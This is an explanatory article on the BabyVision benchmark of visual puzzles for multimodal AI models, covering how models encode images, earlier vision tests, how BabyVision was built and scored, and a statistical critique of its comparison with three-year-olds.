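# BabyVision: the January 2026 test on which most AI models scored below three-year-olds

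## Multimodal models and what was known about their sight before 2026

BabyVision is a set of 388 picture puzzles, released in January 2026, that tests basic sight in AI models. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) reported in *BabyVision* that most leading models scored below the average three-year-old on a 20-question pilot version. On the full test, the best model scored 49.7%, compared with 94.1% for adults. Later models have done much better.

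BabyVision tests multimodal models, which are language models that take images as well as text. The paper calls them "multimodal large language models", or MLLMs. They do well on material that people need years of education for. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 49.7% on BabyVision, scores 87% on MMMU, a collection of college-level exam questions with pictures. The MMMU figure comes from a results table in *Seed2.0*, a page by the Chinese developer ByteDance Seed about its own models. Some knowledge of how a model takes in a picture makes it easier to understand how it can do well on the exam and fail the children's puzzles.

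### How an image reaches a language model

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. It represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. A multimodal model must also turn pixels into vectors of the same kind.

The software first cuts the image into a grid of small square patches and converts the pixel values of each patch into a vector. One version of CLIP, an OpenAI image model that many open multimodal models have used, cuts an image 224 pixels on a side into patches 14 pixels on a side. The grid is 16 by 16, or 256 patches.

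The patches then go through the vision encoder, a neural network that passes information between them over many layers, so the vector for a patch of fur also carries information about the dog around it. The encoder's training determines which details it keeps. OpenAI trained CLIP to match images with their captions, which favours the kinds of detail people put into captions.

An adapter, usually a small network, converts the encoder's output into the kind of vector that the language model uses for words. These vectors, called visual tokens, each usually represent a small patch of the image. The language model receives them in one sequence with the tokens of the question. It then works as it does on plain text, computing how likely each possible next token is, adding one to the sequence, and repeating until the answer is complete. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of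 models, several of which Chen and colleagues tested, that accept interleaved text, images and video in sequences of up to 256K tokens.

In most such models, the encoder processes the image without using the question. Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues (2024) called this "late fusion" in *Vision language models are blind* and suspected that it was a source of error. To tell whether two lines cross, a person looks again at the place where they come close, but a late-fusion model has to answer from visual tokens the encoder has already produced.

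The number of tokens also limits how much visual detail reaches the model. *ResVision* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives this number as roughly N = s²WH/p², where W and H are the image's width and height in pixels, p is the side length in pixels of the area each visual token covers, and s is the factor by which the software first enlarges the image. With p at 32, an image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels requires about 980 tokens. Doubling its width and height raises the number to about 3,900. Enlargement adds no information to the image, but it spreads fine details over more tokens, which can determine whether those details are preserved.

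Zhan and colleagues measured how much visual signal Qwen 3.8-Flash-Next, a 2026 model, loses internally. Its final visual tokens retained 99.5% of the signal from uniform areas but 44.7% from patterns that repeat eight times within the width of one token. A linear readout could recover patterns finer than 16 repeats per token right after the patch stage, but only up to 0.77 repeats per token after the full encoder.

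In a second experiment, the team tested what happens after the encoder. They drew strips with 6 to 20 objects spread across ten token positions and trained a linear classifier to read the count from the visual tokens. The classifier was right on every held-out strip. Given the same strips, the language model was right 93% to 100% of the time when there was less than one object per token. Its accuracy fell to 26.7% at exactly one object per token and to zero above that. Detail can therefore be lost in the encoder, or it can reach the language model and still be missing from the answer.

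### Thinking mode and benchmark scores

Many current models offer a thinking mode, in which the model writes out intermediate reasoning before it answers. This reasoning is text, generated one token at a time like the rest of the output. It lets the model describe each option, compare them and correct a first guess. But unless the model also has a tool for cropping or enlarging the picture, thinking adds no visual tokens, so it cannot recover details that the encoder dropped.

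On *BLINK-Twice* (2025), a test of reasoning about what is in an image, written-out reasoning helped only in part, and models that reasoned in language still depended on what they had first perceived. In Chen and colleagues' January tests, the largest Qwen3-VL model scored 22.2% with thinking and 19.5% without. More thinking can now bring much larger gains, apparently when the model can re-examine the image. In Zhan and colleagues' tests, Kimi K3 had automatic resizing and a cropping tool, and it scored 58.1% on BabyVision at low reasoning effort and 80.8% at the maximum.

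A benchmark score is the percentage of a fixed set of questions that a model answers correctly. A score is easier to interpret alongside the score expected from guessing (25% on four-option multiple choice) and people's scores on the same questions. It also matters whether a model needs to see the pictures to answer the questions, and researchers found in 2024 that many questions with pictures could be answered without them.

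### Four warnings from 2024

*Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024) measured how well models could answer questions from visual benchmarks without the images. Google's GeminiPro, used as a text-only language model, scored 42.9% on MMMU, where random choice would give 22.1%. The vision version of GeminiPro, given the images, scored 44.4%, which was 1.5 points higher.

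Some questions contained their own answers ("What is the shape of the round dirt circle?"), and others needed only general knowledge, such as the capital of Nebraska. Models had probably memorized some answers too. Sphinx-X-MoE scored 43.6% on MMMU without images, 17.9 points above the language model it was built on, which suggests that the exam questions had leaked into its multimodal training data.

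A new test, MMStar, was built to fix this problem. Its makers removed every question that more than two of eight language models could answer without seeing the images, and human reviewers then picked 1,500 from the rest. OpenAI's multimodal model GPT-4V scored highest, with 57.1%. The models' scores without images establish that MMMU was a poor measure of their sight, but not how good that sight was.

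*Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) introduced MMVP, a test of sight that targeted the vision encoder. The researchers searched large photo collections for "CLIP-blind pairs", pairs of images that CLIP encoded almost identically (a similarity above 0.95, where 1 is the maximum) but that DINOv2, an encoder trained without text, encoded clearly differently (below 0.6). They wrote 300 plain questions about the differences in 150 pairs, such as whether a dog faces left or right. A model earned credit only if it answered both questions in a pair correctly, so guessing would give 25%.

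People answered 95.7% of the questions correctly. Every model except GPT-4V and Gemini scored below the guessing rate, and GPT-4V was more than 50 points behind people. Two open models built on CLIP, LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, tended to be weak on the same kinds of pattern as CLIP, with a correlation above 0.7. This suggests that the weakness comes from the encoder, though the correlation is based on only nine kinds of pattern. Larger versions of CLIP improved on just two of the nine.

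Fu, Hu and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4 did well on older multimodal tests when they replaced the image with a detailed written description. For *BLINK*, they wanted tasks where a description would be little use, so they took 14 from classical computer vision, such as judging which of two marked points is nearer the camera, matching a point in one photograph to a point in another, and choosing the piece that completes a jigsaw. The test has 3,807 multiple-choice questions, most of which people can solve at a glance.

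People scored 95.70%, by coincidence the same figure as on MMVP. GPT-4V scored 51.26%, about 13 percentage points better than guessing. Specialist vision programs did far better than GPT-4V, beating it by 62.8 percentage points at matching locations between photographs. The images therefore contained enough information for software to find the answers, but general-purpose models could not do so reliably.

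The plainest of the four tests is BlindTest, from Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues. They took the idea from eye examinations but avoided real eye charts, which are all over the internet and which GPT-4o already read well. Their seven tasks use lines, circles and squares:

- counting how often two line graphs cross
- judging whether two circles touch or overlap
- naming the circled letter in a word
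- counting overlapping shapes, as in the Olympic rings
- counting nested squares
- counting the rows and columns of a grid
- counting the single-coloured routes between two stations on a small subway map

Four leading models averaged 58.07%, while guessing would score 24%. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 77.84%. The team assumed human accuracy was 100%, which seems fair for these drawings. The models struggled mainly with crowding. Most improved, some to nearly 100%, when the team spaced the shapes or letters farther apart. Slow-thinking models did no better than ordinary ones (71.59% against 72.75%).

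Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues then checked where the failure occurred. They trained linear probes on the encoder output of two small open models, for the touching circles and the crossing lines, and the probes were right at least 99.47% of the time. The encoder output therefore contained the information needed to answer, and the language model failed to use it, which is close to the opposite of the diagnosis in *Eyes Wide Shut?* A probe has an easier task than a language model because it learns only one question, and high probe accuracy on two tasks is little evidence about the other five. But the two diagnoses are compatible, since *Eyes Wide Shut?* selected the MMVP images because CLIP confused them, and the circles were not selected that way. Zhan and colleagues also found both kinds of loss in the single model they probed. Chen and colleagues later blamed a "verbalization bottleneck",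 the idea that models lose visual detail because they reason about images in language.

Scores on all four tests have since climbed. In November 2026 Zhan and colleagues tested Kimi K3, Qwen 3.8, GLM 5.3 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash without tools. The models scored 80% to 82% on MMStar and 79% to 85% on a 400-question sample of BLINK, at least ten points below the human figure for BLINK. On MMVP they answered 85% to 90% of single questions correctly. This can be compared with the 95.7% for people, but not with the 2024 model scores, which counted pairs of questions. A model that gets 85% of single questions right could get 70% to 85% of pairs right, depending on how many of its errors occur in the same pair. None of the four models comes from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, whose best models may do better.

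Some models answer almost all of BlindTest correctly. ByteDance Seed lists 98.6% for its own Seed2.0 Pro, 97.5% for Gemini 3 Pro, 84.2% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and 77.2% for Claude Opus 4.5. Gemini 3 Pro could count crossings and nested squares almost without error, but it still got half of BabyVision wrong. Success with simple shapes had not carried over to puzzles that combine several such judgements or need a longer search.

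### What infants and young children can see

Chen and colleagues cite BLINK, MMVP and MMStar as forerunners of BabyVision. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a later test of the same kind, also groups BabyVision with these benchmarks as a recent attempt to define "basic visual ability", and describes BabyVision's subject as early-stage human visual perception. Chen and colleagues drew on developmental psychology for that subject.

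According to their summary of the research, infants in their first months can tell shapes and textures apart, follow moving objects and perceive depth. By three to four months, they expect an object to go on existing when it is hidden, which is called object permanence, and can track a ball that rolls behind a screen and comes out the other side. Under psychologist Elizabeth Spelke's core knowledge hypothesis, such abilities come from innate systems for representing objects, space, number and agents, none of which depends on language. Between the ages of three and six, children make complex visual discriminations, understand spatial transformations and recognise patterns. They can often trace a path or complete a pattern by drawing before they can explain what they did.

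The infant findings and the preschool findings are different kinds of evidence. Infants cannot follow instructions or answer questions, so much of the research on them relies on how long they look at things. For example, an experimenter shows a toy going behind a screen, removes the screen, and times how long the infant looks when the toy is there and when it has vanished. If infants look longer when it has vanished, the experimenter infers that they expected it to be there.

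A printed puzzle demands much more, because the child has to understand the task, keep it in mind, search the page, compare the candidates and choose one. A four-month-old who follows a ball behind a screen could not follow one line through a tangle on paper, even though both tasks involve keeping track of one thing through an interruption. The infant studies are good evidence that basic visual abilities come before language, but weak evidence for calling the puzzles themselves "pre-linguistic", as Chen and colleagues sometimes come close to doing. The youngest children in their comparison were three, an age at which most children already talk in sentences. Finding out how hard the puzzles are for small children requires testing small children on them.

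## How the BabyVision test was built and scored

UniPat AI and xbench, a group that runs AI benchmarks, released BabyVision on 10 January 2026. Some of the paper's 29 authors work at Alibaba, Moonshot AI and StepFun, and others at several universities. The paper tests multimodal models made by these three companies, which is a possible source of bias. Chen and colleagues later presented *BabyVision* at ICML 2026, a major machine-learning conference. UniPat AI hosts the leaderboard and a public code repository, *BabyVision*, which contains the questions, the scoring programs and the results of the January tests, so anyone can test another model.

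### From children's puzzles to 388 questions

The team started from children's textbooks and vision tests and sorted the skills they found into four categories. Fine-grained discrimination means telling very similar shapes apart, and visual tracking means following a line or path. Spatial perception means working out a solid form, including its hidden parts, from a flat picture. Visual pattern recognition means finding the rule that connects a set of figures. The team divided these categories into 22 subtypes, such as mazes, paper folding and finding the odd one out.

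The researchers chose about 100 seed images as examples of what they wanted, then used reverse image search, which finds pictures on the web similar to a given one, to collect about 4,000 candidates. Annotators wrote solutions explaining how each picture leads to its answer, and two independent experts reviewed the questions. The finished test has 388 questions.

This method gave the team puzzles in many drawing styles, closer to a child's workbook than the bare circles and lines of BlindTest. It also gave them less control. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues could move two shapes apart and see whether accuracy rose, but a puzzle found on the web has a fixed spacing and difficulty. The type of puzzle also does not determine how hard a set will be. A larger set that the team later built in a similar way, for training, was much easier for the model they trained on it. Because the candidates came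 from the web, models may also have seen some of the pictures in training.

Expert review makes errors in the answer key less likely but does not rule them out. In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026) looked for suspicious answers in the key to MMStar, one of the 2024 tests. On 134 of its 1,500 questions, every model that gave a readable answer chose the same option, and the key listed a different one. Such questions were most common in the perception categories. The key may still be right on these questions, because models often share mistakes. When two of the tested models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 64% to 74% of the time.

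Sixteen adults, all with at least a bachelor's degree, took the full BabyVision test and averaged 94.1%. A careful adult would normally be marked wrong on a question with an incorrect answer key, so incorrect keys probably affect no more than about 6% of the questions. Some of that 6% must be ordinary human error.

### Four of the puzzles

*BabyVision*, a documentation page for the benchmark-running toolkit EvalScope, includes one complete fine-grained discrimination puzzle. The picture shows 49 nearly identical tigers in seven rows of seven, and the solver has to give the row and column of the one that differs. The answer is (4,7), because the tiger in the fourth row and seventh column has no ears. The difference is obvious once someone points it out, but finding it can mean checking dozens of tigers.

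In one visual tracking puzzle, tangled lines connect a plastic cup, an old newspaper and an apple core to three coloured bins. The solver must follow each line to find which bin the item goes into, and switching lines at a crossing can lead to the wrong one. The cup goes into the blue bin, the newspaper into the yellow and the apple core into the green.

In one spatial perception puzzle, the solver sees a three-dimensional structure with an arrow beside it and chooses the drawing that shows the view from the arrow's direction. Tall parts hide lower parts behind them, so the solver has to work out which heights are still visible in outline from that side.

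One visual pattern recognition puzzle shows a series of octagons divided into coloured segments, with a question mark in place of one. The solver chooses which of three figures continues the pattern. Chen and colleagues say the rule lies in how the structure changes, so a solver who follows only the positions of the colours can choose the wrong figure.

The subtypes differ a good deal in size:

| Category | Subtype | Questions |
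|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained discrimination (163) | Count Same Patterns | 35 |
| | Find the Shadow | 23 |
| | 2D Pattern Completion | 20 |
| | Pattern and Color Completion | 20 |
| | Count Clusters | 18 |
| | Find the Same | 17 |
| | Find the Different | 16 |
| | Reconstruction | 14 |
| Visual tracking (83) | Recognize Numbers and Letters | 23 |
| | Maze | 20 |
| | Connect the Lines | 19 |
| | Metro Map | 12 |
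| | Lines Observation | 9 |
| Spatial perception (91) | 3D Views | 27 |
| | Count 3D Blocks | 22 |
| | 3D Pattern Completion | 18 |
| | 3D Cube Unfold | 12 |
| | Paper Folding | 12 |
| Visual pattern recognition (51) | Overlay Patterns | 17 |
| | Logic Patterns | 14 |
| | Mirroring Patterns | 10 |
| | Rotation Patterns | 10 |

Every question counts equally towards the overall score, so fine-grained discrimination makes up 42% of it and visual pattern recognition 13%. A model that improved only at spotting small differences could therefore raise its overall score substantially. Scores for single subtypes are less reliable because each subtype has so few questions. On Lines Observation, one more correct answer in a run raises the subtype score for that run by 11 percentage points.

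### From an answer to a score

Of the 388 questions, 135 are multiple choice and 253 are fill-in questions that call for a short answer, such as a number, a pair of coordinates or a list of matches. The model receives the picture and the question, followed by an instruction to think and to put its final answer in a marked box. The prompt includes no worked examples. In the January tests, Chen and colleagues ran the closed commercial models in thinking mode with the largest reasoning budget available.

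Software can check a multiple-choice letter directly, but the same fill-in answer can be written in different ways, such as "Row 4, column 7" and "(4,7)". Chen and colleagues therefore used a language model, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, as the judge. It receives the question, the correct answer and the tested model's output, but not the picture, because it only compares two answers. Its instructions are to ignore differences in phrasing, to reject answers that are incomplete or that add incorrect facts, and to return only "True" or "False". The written solutions do not affect the score.

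BabyVision gives no partial credit. A model that matches one item to the right bin but swaps the other two gets zero, the same as a model that ignores the lines. A model that finds the earless tiger but writes (7,4), with the column first, should also get zero. This rule is fair because the tiger question explains the order with an example, but it means that a wrong answer can come from a reporting error as well as a failure of sight.

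The effect of the choice of judge on scores is uncertain. Degtiarev and colleagues rescored three models on MMStar by matching letters, without a language-model judge, and none of their conclusions changed. The two methods disagreed only on answers from one model, which responded in free prose to 10% of the questions. MMStar is entirely multiple choice, though, and BabyVision relies more on the judge. Still, comparing a short answer with a known key is easy for a strong language model, and errors in it are unlikely to explain gaps of ten or twenty points. They could affect comparisons between close scores from different laboratories, which may not use the same judge. UniPat AI's example set-up names OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as the judge, with Qwen-Max as an alternative, and EvalScope lets the user choose.

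A model's answers vary between attempts, so the test is run several times. The score for each run is the percentage of the 388 questions answered correctly, and the reported score is the average across runs. Chen and colleagues report three runs, but some of their figures fit only an even number. For example, Gemini 3 Pro averaged 83.3% on the nine Lines Observation questions, which is 7.5 correct answers. That average would require an impossible total of 22.5 correct answers over three runs, but a total of 15 over two. If Gemini did take the full test twice, its average of 49.7% and reported standard deviation of 2.6 points imply scores of about 47% and 52%.

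The choice of questions is a second source of uncertainty, which repeating the test does not reduce. If the 388 puzzles are treated as a random sample of those the team might have used, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 2.5 points. A lead of two or three points is therefore weak evidence that one model is better than another at such puzzles in general, though comparing the two models question by question could give a firmer answer.

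### What guessing would score

*Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026), a study of how training changes the way multimodal models use images, gives a simple rule for estimating the score from guessing. A multiple-choice question with k options contributes 1/k, a free-form question contributes zero, and the guessing score is the average over all the questions. If every multiple-choice question in BabyVision had four options, the result would be

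0.25 × 135 / 388 = 8.7%.

The number of options varies. A puzzle about a missing piece in a hexagonal structure has four, but the octagon puzzle has three. The estimate would rise to 11.6% if every multiple-choice question had three options and fall to 5.8% if every one had six. About 9% is a reasonable central figure for the multiple-choice questions alone.

This estimate is somewhat low because it treats the fill-in questions as impossible to guess. A blind guess names the right tiger only 1 time in 49. But three items can be matched to three different bins in only six ways, so a guess there is right one time in six, more often than on a multiple-choice question with seven options. Small counts are also fairly easy to guess. If blind guesses were right on 5% of the fill-in questions, they would add 3.3 points to the total.

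Some questions recorded as fill-in may also be choices between drawn options. In their judging rules for a later version of the test, in which models draw their answers, Chen and colleagues describe the task in 12 of the subtypes as selecting an option. These subtypes contain 197 questions in the full test, 62 more than are marked as multiple choice. If all 197 offered four options, guessing on them alone would earn 12.7% on the full test. The true score from guessing is probably between 9% and the low teens. Several models scored 12% to 15% in January, which is hard to distinguish from guessing without looking at the subtypes one by one.

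Correcting for guessing can change how much a test seems to depend on its images. *Same Reward, Different Skills* measured how much of its accuracy a small model kept when the images were removed. The model kept 83% on BLINK and 85% on the multiple-choice part of MathVerse, a set of mathematics problems with diagrams. Subtracting the guessing score from the accuracy both with and without images lowered these shares to 27% on BLINK and 66% on MathVerse, so most of the accuracy the model had kept on BLINK was luck.

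### How far the puzzles are independent of language

Chen and colleagues describe BabyVision as a test of "core visual abilities independent of linguistic knowledge". That is largely right if it means that a model cannot answer from facts it has read. Knowing about tigers does not help anyone find the one without ears, and the question's wording gives no clue to its position. The bin puzzle is a partial exception, because green bins take food waste in many places and a model could place the apple core correctly without following its line.

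The usual way to check whether a test requires vision is to remove the images, as researchers did with MMMU in 2024. Scores should fall sharply, as they did on *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a later test with 522 visual tasks. GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6% with the images and other media and 6.6% without them. Without them, it passed 67 tasks at least once in three attempts but only four on all three, as expected from lucky guesses. Chen and colleagues don't report running BabyVision without images, but scores would probably also fall to about the guessing level, since its questions give little information about what is in the pictures.

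The description is less accurate about what the solver has to do. The questions average 25.9 words, and the tiger question has about 50. To answer it, a solver has to understand what counts as different, number the rows and columns, and write the two numbers in the required order. Another 75 questions are in subtypes that ask for a count, and 23 are in one that involves recognising numbers and letters. These 98 questions make up a quarter of the test and require symbols that children learn through language or at school.

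These demands probably cause the models little trouble. They follow short written instructions well, and a model that can answer college exam questions is unlikely to fail a maze task because it misunderstood the instructions. Putting a location into words may be harder. A person who spots the odd tiger can point to it, but a model must count to find its row and column, and can lose its place. The full test therefore measures some counting and reporting as well as sight, in proportions that vary by subtype.

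Most three-year-olds cannot read a 26-word question or write down a pair of coordinates, so an adult has to explain the task and interpret the reply. Any comparison between models and young children depends on how the adults did this and on which puzzles the children were given.

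## The comparison with 80 children

Chen and colleagues gave 80 children BabyVision-Mini, a 20-question version of the test. The children came from a single school population, with twenty each aged three, six, ten and twelve. The school and the parents gave permission, and the children agreed to take part. Each age group had one 45-minute class period to finish.

The set had to be short enough for young children to finish in one lesson. Chen and colleagues describe the 20 questions as representative samples from diverse categories, and also as strictly visual tasks that need little language or prior knowledge. It is hard to achieve both, because a representative sample of the full test would include puzzles that require coordinates or letters, which few three-year-olds could manage. Twenty questions also cannot cover all 22 subtypes. The paper does not identify the questions, so readers cannot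 check how the team chose between these aims.

The team ran the models on the same set and averaged their scores over repeated runs, whereas each child presumably took the test once.

### The scores

Chen and colleagues published the pilot scores in a bar chart. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily*, a news article about the study, describes the chart with approximate values:

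| Who took the test | Score | Correct answers out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | about 5% | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | about 12% | 2 to 3 |
| GPT-5.2 | about 20% | 4 |
| Three-year-olds | about 40% | 8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | about 45% | 9 |
| Six-year-olds | about 65% | 13 |
| Twelve-year-olds | about 88% | 17 to 18 |

The article gives no value for the ten-year-olds. Its other values agree with what Chen and colleagues report in the paper. Most models scored well below the average three-year-old, and Gemini 3 Pro scored above the three-year-olds but about 20 points below the six-year-olds.

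Each question is worth five points. Gemini 3 Pro therefore got about one more question right than the average three-year-old, and GPT-5.2 got about four fewer. Gemini got about four fewer right than the average six-year-old.

All four models scored lower on the 20 questions than on the full test, where GPT-5.2 reached 34.4% and Grok-4 reached 16.2%. The short set may have been unusually hard for models by chance, or the team may have picked kinds of puzzles that models find difficult. Either way, GPT-5.2's 20-point deficit might have been smaller with other questions. The paper's abstract obscures this problem by comparing Gemini's 49.7% on the full test with the performance of six-year-olds, who did not take that test.

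### How much 20 questions can show

The choice of questions causes much more uncertainty with 20 puzzles than with 388. For a random sample of n questions, of which a model gets a share p right, the standard error of its score is √(p(1 − p)/n). For Gemini 3 Pro this is

√(0.45 × 0.55 / 20) = 0.11, or 11 points.

Gemini's lead over the three-year-olds is less than half of that. A 95% confidence interval around its score runs from about 23% to 67%, which includes the averages of both the three-year-olds and the six-year-olds.

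The gaps below the three-year-olds are larger, and some are hard to attribute to luck. A model that could solve 40% of such puzzles, the same share as the three-year-olds, would get nine or more right on a random set of 20 about 40% of the time, so Gemini's result is consistent with that ability. Such a model would get four or fewer right, as GPT-5.2 did, about 5% of the time. It would get three or fewer right 1.6% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.5 averaged between two and three. It would get at most one right, like Grok-4, about 1 time in 2,000.

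Claude and Grok-4 were therefore almost certainly worse than these three-year-olds at this kind of puzzle, and GPT-5.2 probably was too. Gemini was about level with the three-year-olds. The evidence that Gemini was worse than the six-year-olds is about as strong as the evidence that GPT-5.2 was worse than the three-year-olds, since a model that could solve 65% of such puzzles would get nine or fewer right about 5% of the time.

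These figures slightly overstate the certainty of the comparison because they treat the children's averages as exact. Averaging the scores of 20 children reduces chance variation but doesn't eliminate it. If the scores of individual three-year-olds had a standard deviation of 20 points, their average would have a standard error of 4.5 points, nearly as large as Gemini's lead.

Repeated runs help less than they might seem to. Let pᵢ be a model's chance of answering question i correctly. The variance of its average score over R runs is

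Var(pᵢ)/n + mean[pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)]/(nR).

Increasing R shrinks the second term, which comes from answers that change between runs, but does not affect the first, which comes from the choice of questions. A model that always gave the same answers would still have a standard error of 11 points after three runs. If half the variance of a single run came from each source, three runs would reduce the standard error to 9 points, but no number of runs could bring it below about 8. Chen and colleagues call Gemini the only model "consistently above" the three-year-olds. Even if Gemini scored above them in every run, each run used the same 20 puzzles.

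A paired comparison could be more precise, because the models and the children answered the same questions. If some puzzles are hard for everyone, a sample with many hard ones lowers both scores but barely changes the difference between them. For each question, a researcher would subtract the share of three-year-olds who got it right from the model's result, then calculate the standard error from those 20 differences. Suppose the children's success rate varied from question to question with a standard deviation of 25 points. The standard error of Gemini's lead would be about 12 points if its successes were uncorrelated with the children's, but just under 10 if the correlation were 0.5.

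*LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026) compared models with 1,547 children aged 5 to 12 on six tasks, including vocabulary, mathematics and mental rotation. Within a task, the correlation between what was easy for children and what was easy for models was usually positive but small. Agreement about which tasks were easy was stronger, especially for the more accurate models. BabyVision-Mini mixes several kinds of puzzle, so pairing children's and models' results by question would probably make the comparison somewhat more precise. Only Chen and colleagues may be able to do this, because the file list in their public repository, *BabyVision*, doesn't show the 20 questions or the children's answers.

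### What the three-year-olds had to do

Chen and colleagues do not explain how they put the questions to children who could not read.

The limit of 45 minutes for 20 questions allowed two and a quarter minutes per question if all the children in a group worked at once. If one adult had tested 20 children in turn, each child would have had less than seven seconds per question. The three-year-olds must therefore have had either several adults to help them or one adult who explained each puzzle to the group. Group testing is difficult at that age, since children lose interest, look at what their neighbours are doing and answer out loud.

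The testing procedure could have raised or lowered the children's scores. An adult who explains a maze by running a finger along the first part of the path, or who repeats a question after a wrong answer, gives help that no model received. A child who misunderstands the task, gets tired or runs out of time will score below what their eyesight allows. Scores would also be lower if the team counted unanswered questions as wrong. If tiredness and confusion had the larger effect, the three-year-olds see better than their 40% score suggests, and the weaker models were even further behind them.

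Specialists try to keep these effects small. University of Waterloo's *A better vision test for toddlers* describes an eye test that shows a child four shapes, three of them identical, such as a house among three circles. The child points to the odd one out, and the shapes get smaller until the child can no longer do it. Most children can take the test from 18 months. In the Waterloo study, every participant aged two or over who was meeting developmental milestones completed it with both eyes. BabyVision's tiger puzzle is also an odd-one-out task, but it has 49 tigers and requires a row and a column as the answer, so a three-year-old with excellent sight could fail it.

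LEVANTE, the research network that supplied the children's data for Tan and colleagues, selects questions by their estimated difficulty for each child, to avoid boredom and frustration. A statistical model then puts children who saw different questions on one scale. Even so, the network designed its tasks for children aged five to twelve and was still planning versions for ages two to five. Chen and colleagues gave one fixed set of puzzles to children aged three to twelve. This keeps the comparison simple, but a set that suits twelve-year-olds probably contains puzzles far too hard for most three-year-olds.

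The children's scores rise steeply with age, from about 40% at three to 65% at six and 88% at twelve. This rise would fit a test of visual skills or a test of patience, counting and understanding instructions equally well, since all of these improve a great deal between three and twelve. Because the twelve-year-olds could solve most of the 20 questions, the models' low scores can't be explained by bad drawings or wrong answers in the key.

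### One school

Chen and colleagues concede in a footnote that all the children came from one school population and that results may vary with population, education and culture. The size of the effect is unknown. A school that agrees to take part in AI research may have unusually able pupils, and parents who give permission may differ from those who do not. Some preschools also give children a lot of practice with mazes and matching games. If three-year-olds elsewhere averaged 30%, GPT-5.2 would be two questions behind them, a gap that chance could easily produce. Claude and Grok-4 would still score below the children, but by a smaller margin.

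Age in whole years is a coarse measure for the youngest group. A child who is nearly four has had about a third more time to learn than one who has just turned three, but both count as three-year-olds.

Tan and colleagues are stricter about such comparisons. Their data came from schools in Colombia, a laboratory in Canada and families' homes in Germany, but they do not use it to compare children's abilities across the three countries because the sites recruited and tested children differently. By that standard, the scores from Chen and colleagues' pilot describe the pupils of one school under one set of conditions. They are no more than a reasonable first estimate for three-year-olds in general.

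### "Effortlessly"

The abstract of *BabyVision* opens with a much stronger claim than the scores support. It describes the puzzles as basic visual tasks that people, "even 3-year-olds, can solve effortlessly". The repository's front page has similar wording, and Chen and colleagues kept the claim in the abstract for the ICML conference.

The three-year-olds found the test hard, getting about 12 of the 20 questions wrong. Some of their eight correct answers were probably guesses. If every question had offered four options, a child who guessed throughout would have averaged 25%, and a score of 40% would mean knowing the answer to about 20% of the questions, or four of them. If guessing would have averaged only 10%, a score of 40% would mean knowing about a third of the answers. Under either assumption, the three-year-olds as a group did better than chance. It is unclear whether Claude or Grok-4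 did.

More charitably, the three-year-olds may have found some of the puzzles effortless and been unable to do the others at all, which is compatible with an average of 40%. To show this, Chen and colleagues would need to publish the results for each question. Those results would also show whether the models failed on the puzzles that the youngest children found easy. The averages do show that the three-year-olds solved some puzzles that GPT-5.2 usually got wrong, because they solved about eight and it solved about four. They don't show the same for Gemini 3 Pro, because all of the children's correct answers could, in principle, have been on the nine puzzles that it solved.

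The repository also includes the question of whether multimodal models can "see like a 3-year-old". Similar totals are poor evidence of similar sight, because two test-takers can reach the same score by solving different puzzles. Tan and colleagues found several such differences between children and models. Children were better at mentally rotating flat shapes than solid ones, while the models did better with solid ones. In mathematics, the children struggled with fractions and multiplication, but the models had most trouble counting objects in a picture. It would be misleading to say that Gemini sees like a three-year-old even if their scores matched exactly.

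The comparison supports the claim that several leading models of January 2026 did worse than three-year-olds from one school on 20 puzzles. The best model did about as well as those three-year-olds and probably worse than six-year-olds. This is still remarkable for systems that could pass college-level exams. The larger claim, that the models were far behind human sight, does not depend on the children, since adults scored 94.1% on the full 388 questions.

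### In the press and among psychologists

The Decoder reported the main result accurately in the body of its article. It mentioned the 80 children and wrote that most of the models scored below the average for three-year-olds, while Gemini 3 Pro beat that group but trailed six-year-olds by about 20 percentage points. The headline and opening sentence are less careful. According to the headline, "even the best" models fail at tasks that toddlers handle easily, but the best model outscored the three-year-olds, who failed most of the questions. The opening sentence adds that toddlers master these tasks "before they learn to speak".

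Much of this exaggeration started with Chen and colleagues, who used the word "effortlessly" and introduced the test with research on what infants can see in their first months. The Decoder went further and wrote that people develop the tested skills in the first months of life, although the infant studies did not use puzzles of this kind.

Developmental psychologists seem to have published little about the pilot. The closest thing to a comment comes from Tan and colleagues, a Stanford team that includes the developmental psychologist Michael Frank. They cite BabyVision as one of several recent benchmarks that test models on abilities researchers typically study in children, but leave it out of their list of benchmarks that compare models directly with data from children, without giving a reason. They criticize all these earlier benchmarks for using tasks that researchers had not checked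 for reliability and validity by the methods of psychological testing. A reliable test gives a child about the same score on another day or with another set of similar questions. A valid test measures the ability it is supposed to measure, which for BabyVision-Mini would mean sight rather than, for example, the ability to concentrate for 45 minutes.

Tan and colleagues' own test has between dozens and several hundred questions per task. They still consider those numbers relatively small and want more questions to make the results more precise. BabyVision-Mini has 20 questions in total across all its types of puzzle.

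Tan and colleagues' results support the view that models were weak at some visual tasks that children can do. All the models they tested, including GPT 5.3 and Gemini 3 Flash, were close to chance at mental rotation, and even the best ones struggled to complete patterns in a grid of pictures. The same models did well on vocabulary and sentence understanding. Tan and colleagues shrank every image to 512 by 512 pixels, which may have removed some detail. The youngest children they tested were five.

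Better evidence about three-year-olds comes from a different task. Vlad Ayzenberg, a psychologist at Temple University, and researchers at Emory University compared 3- to 5-year-olds with computer vision models at recognising objects (Temple University, 2025). The children outperformed the best models available, except for some that had trained on more visual experience than a person could ever have. Ayzenberg concluded that human sight needs far less data than current AI and that even young children's perception is "extremely robust". Three-year-olds recognise objects all day, so this task is closer to what they find effortless than a page of 49 tigers is.

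## Results on the full test in January 2026

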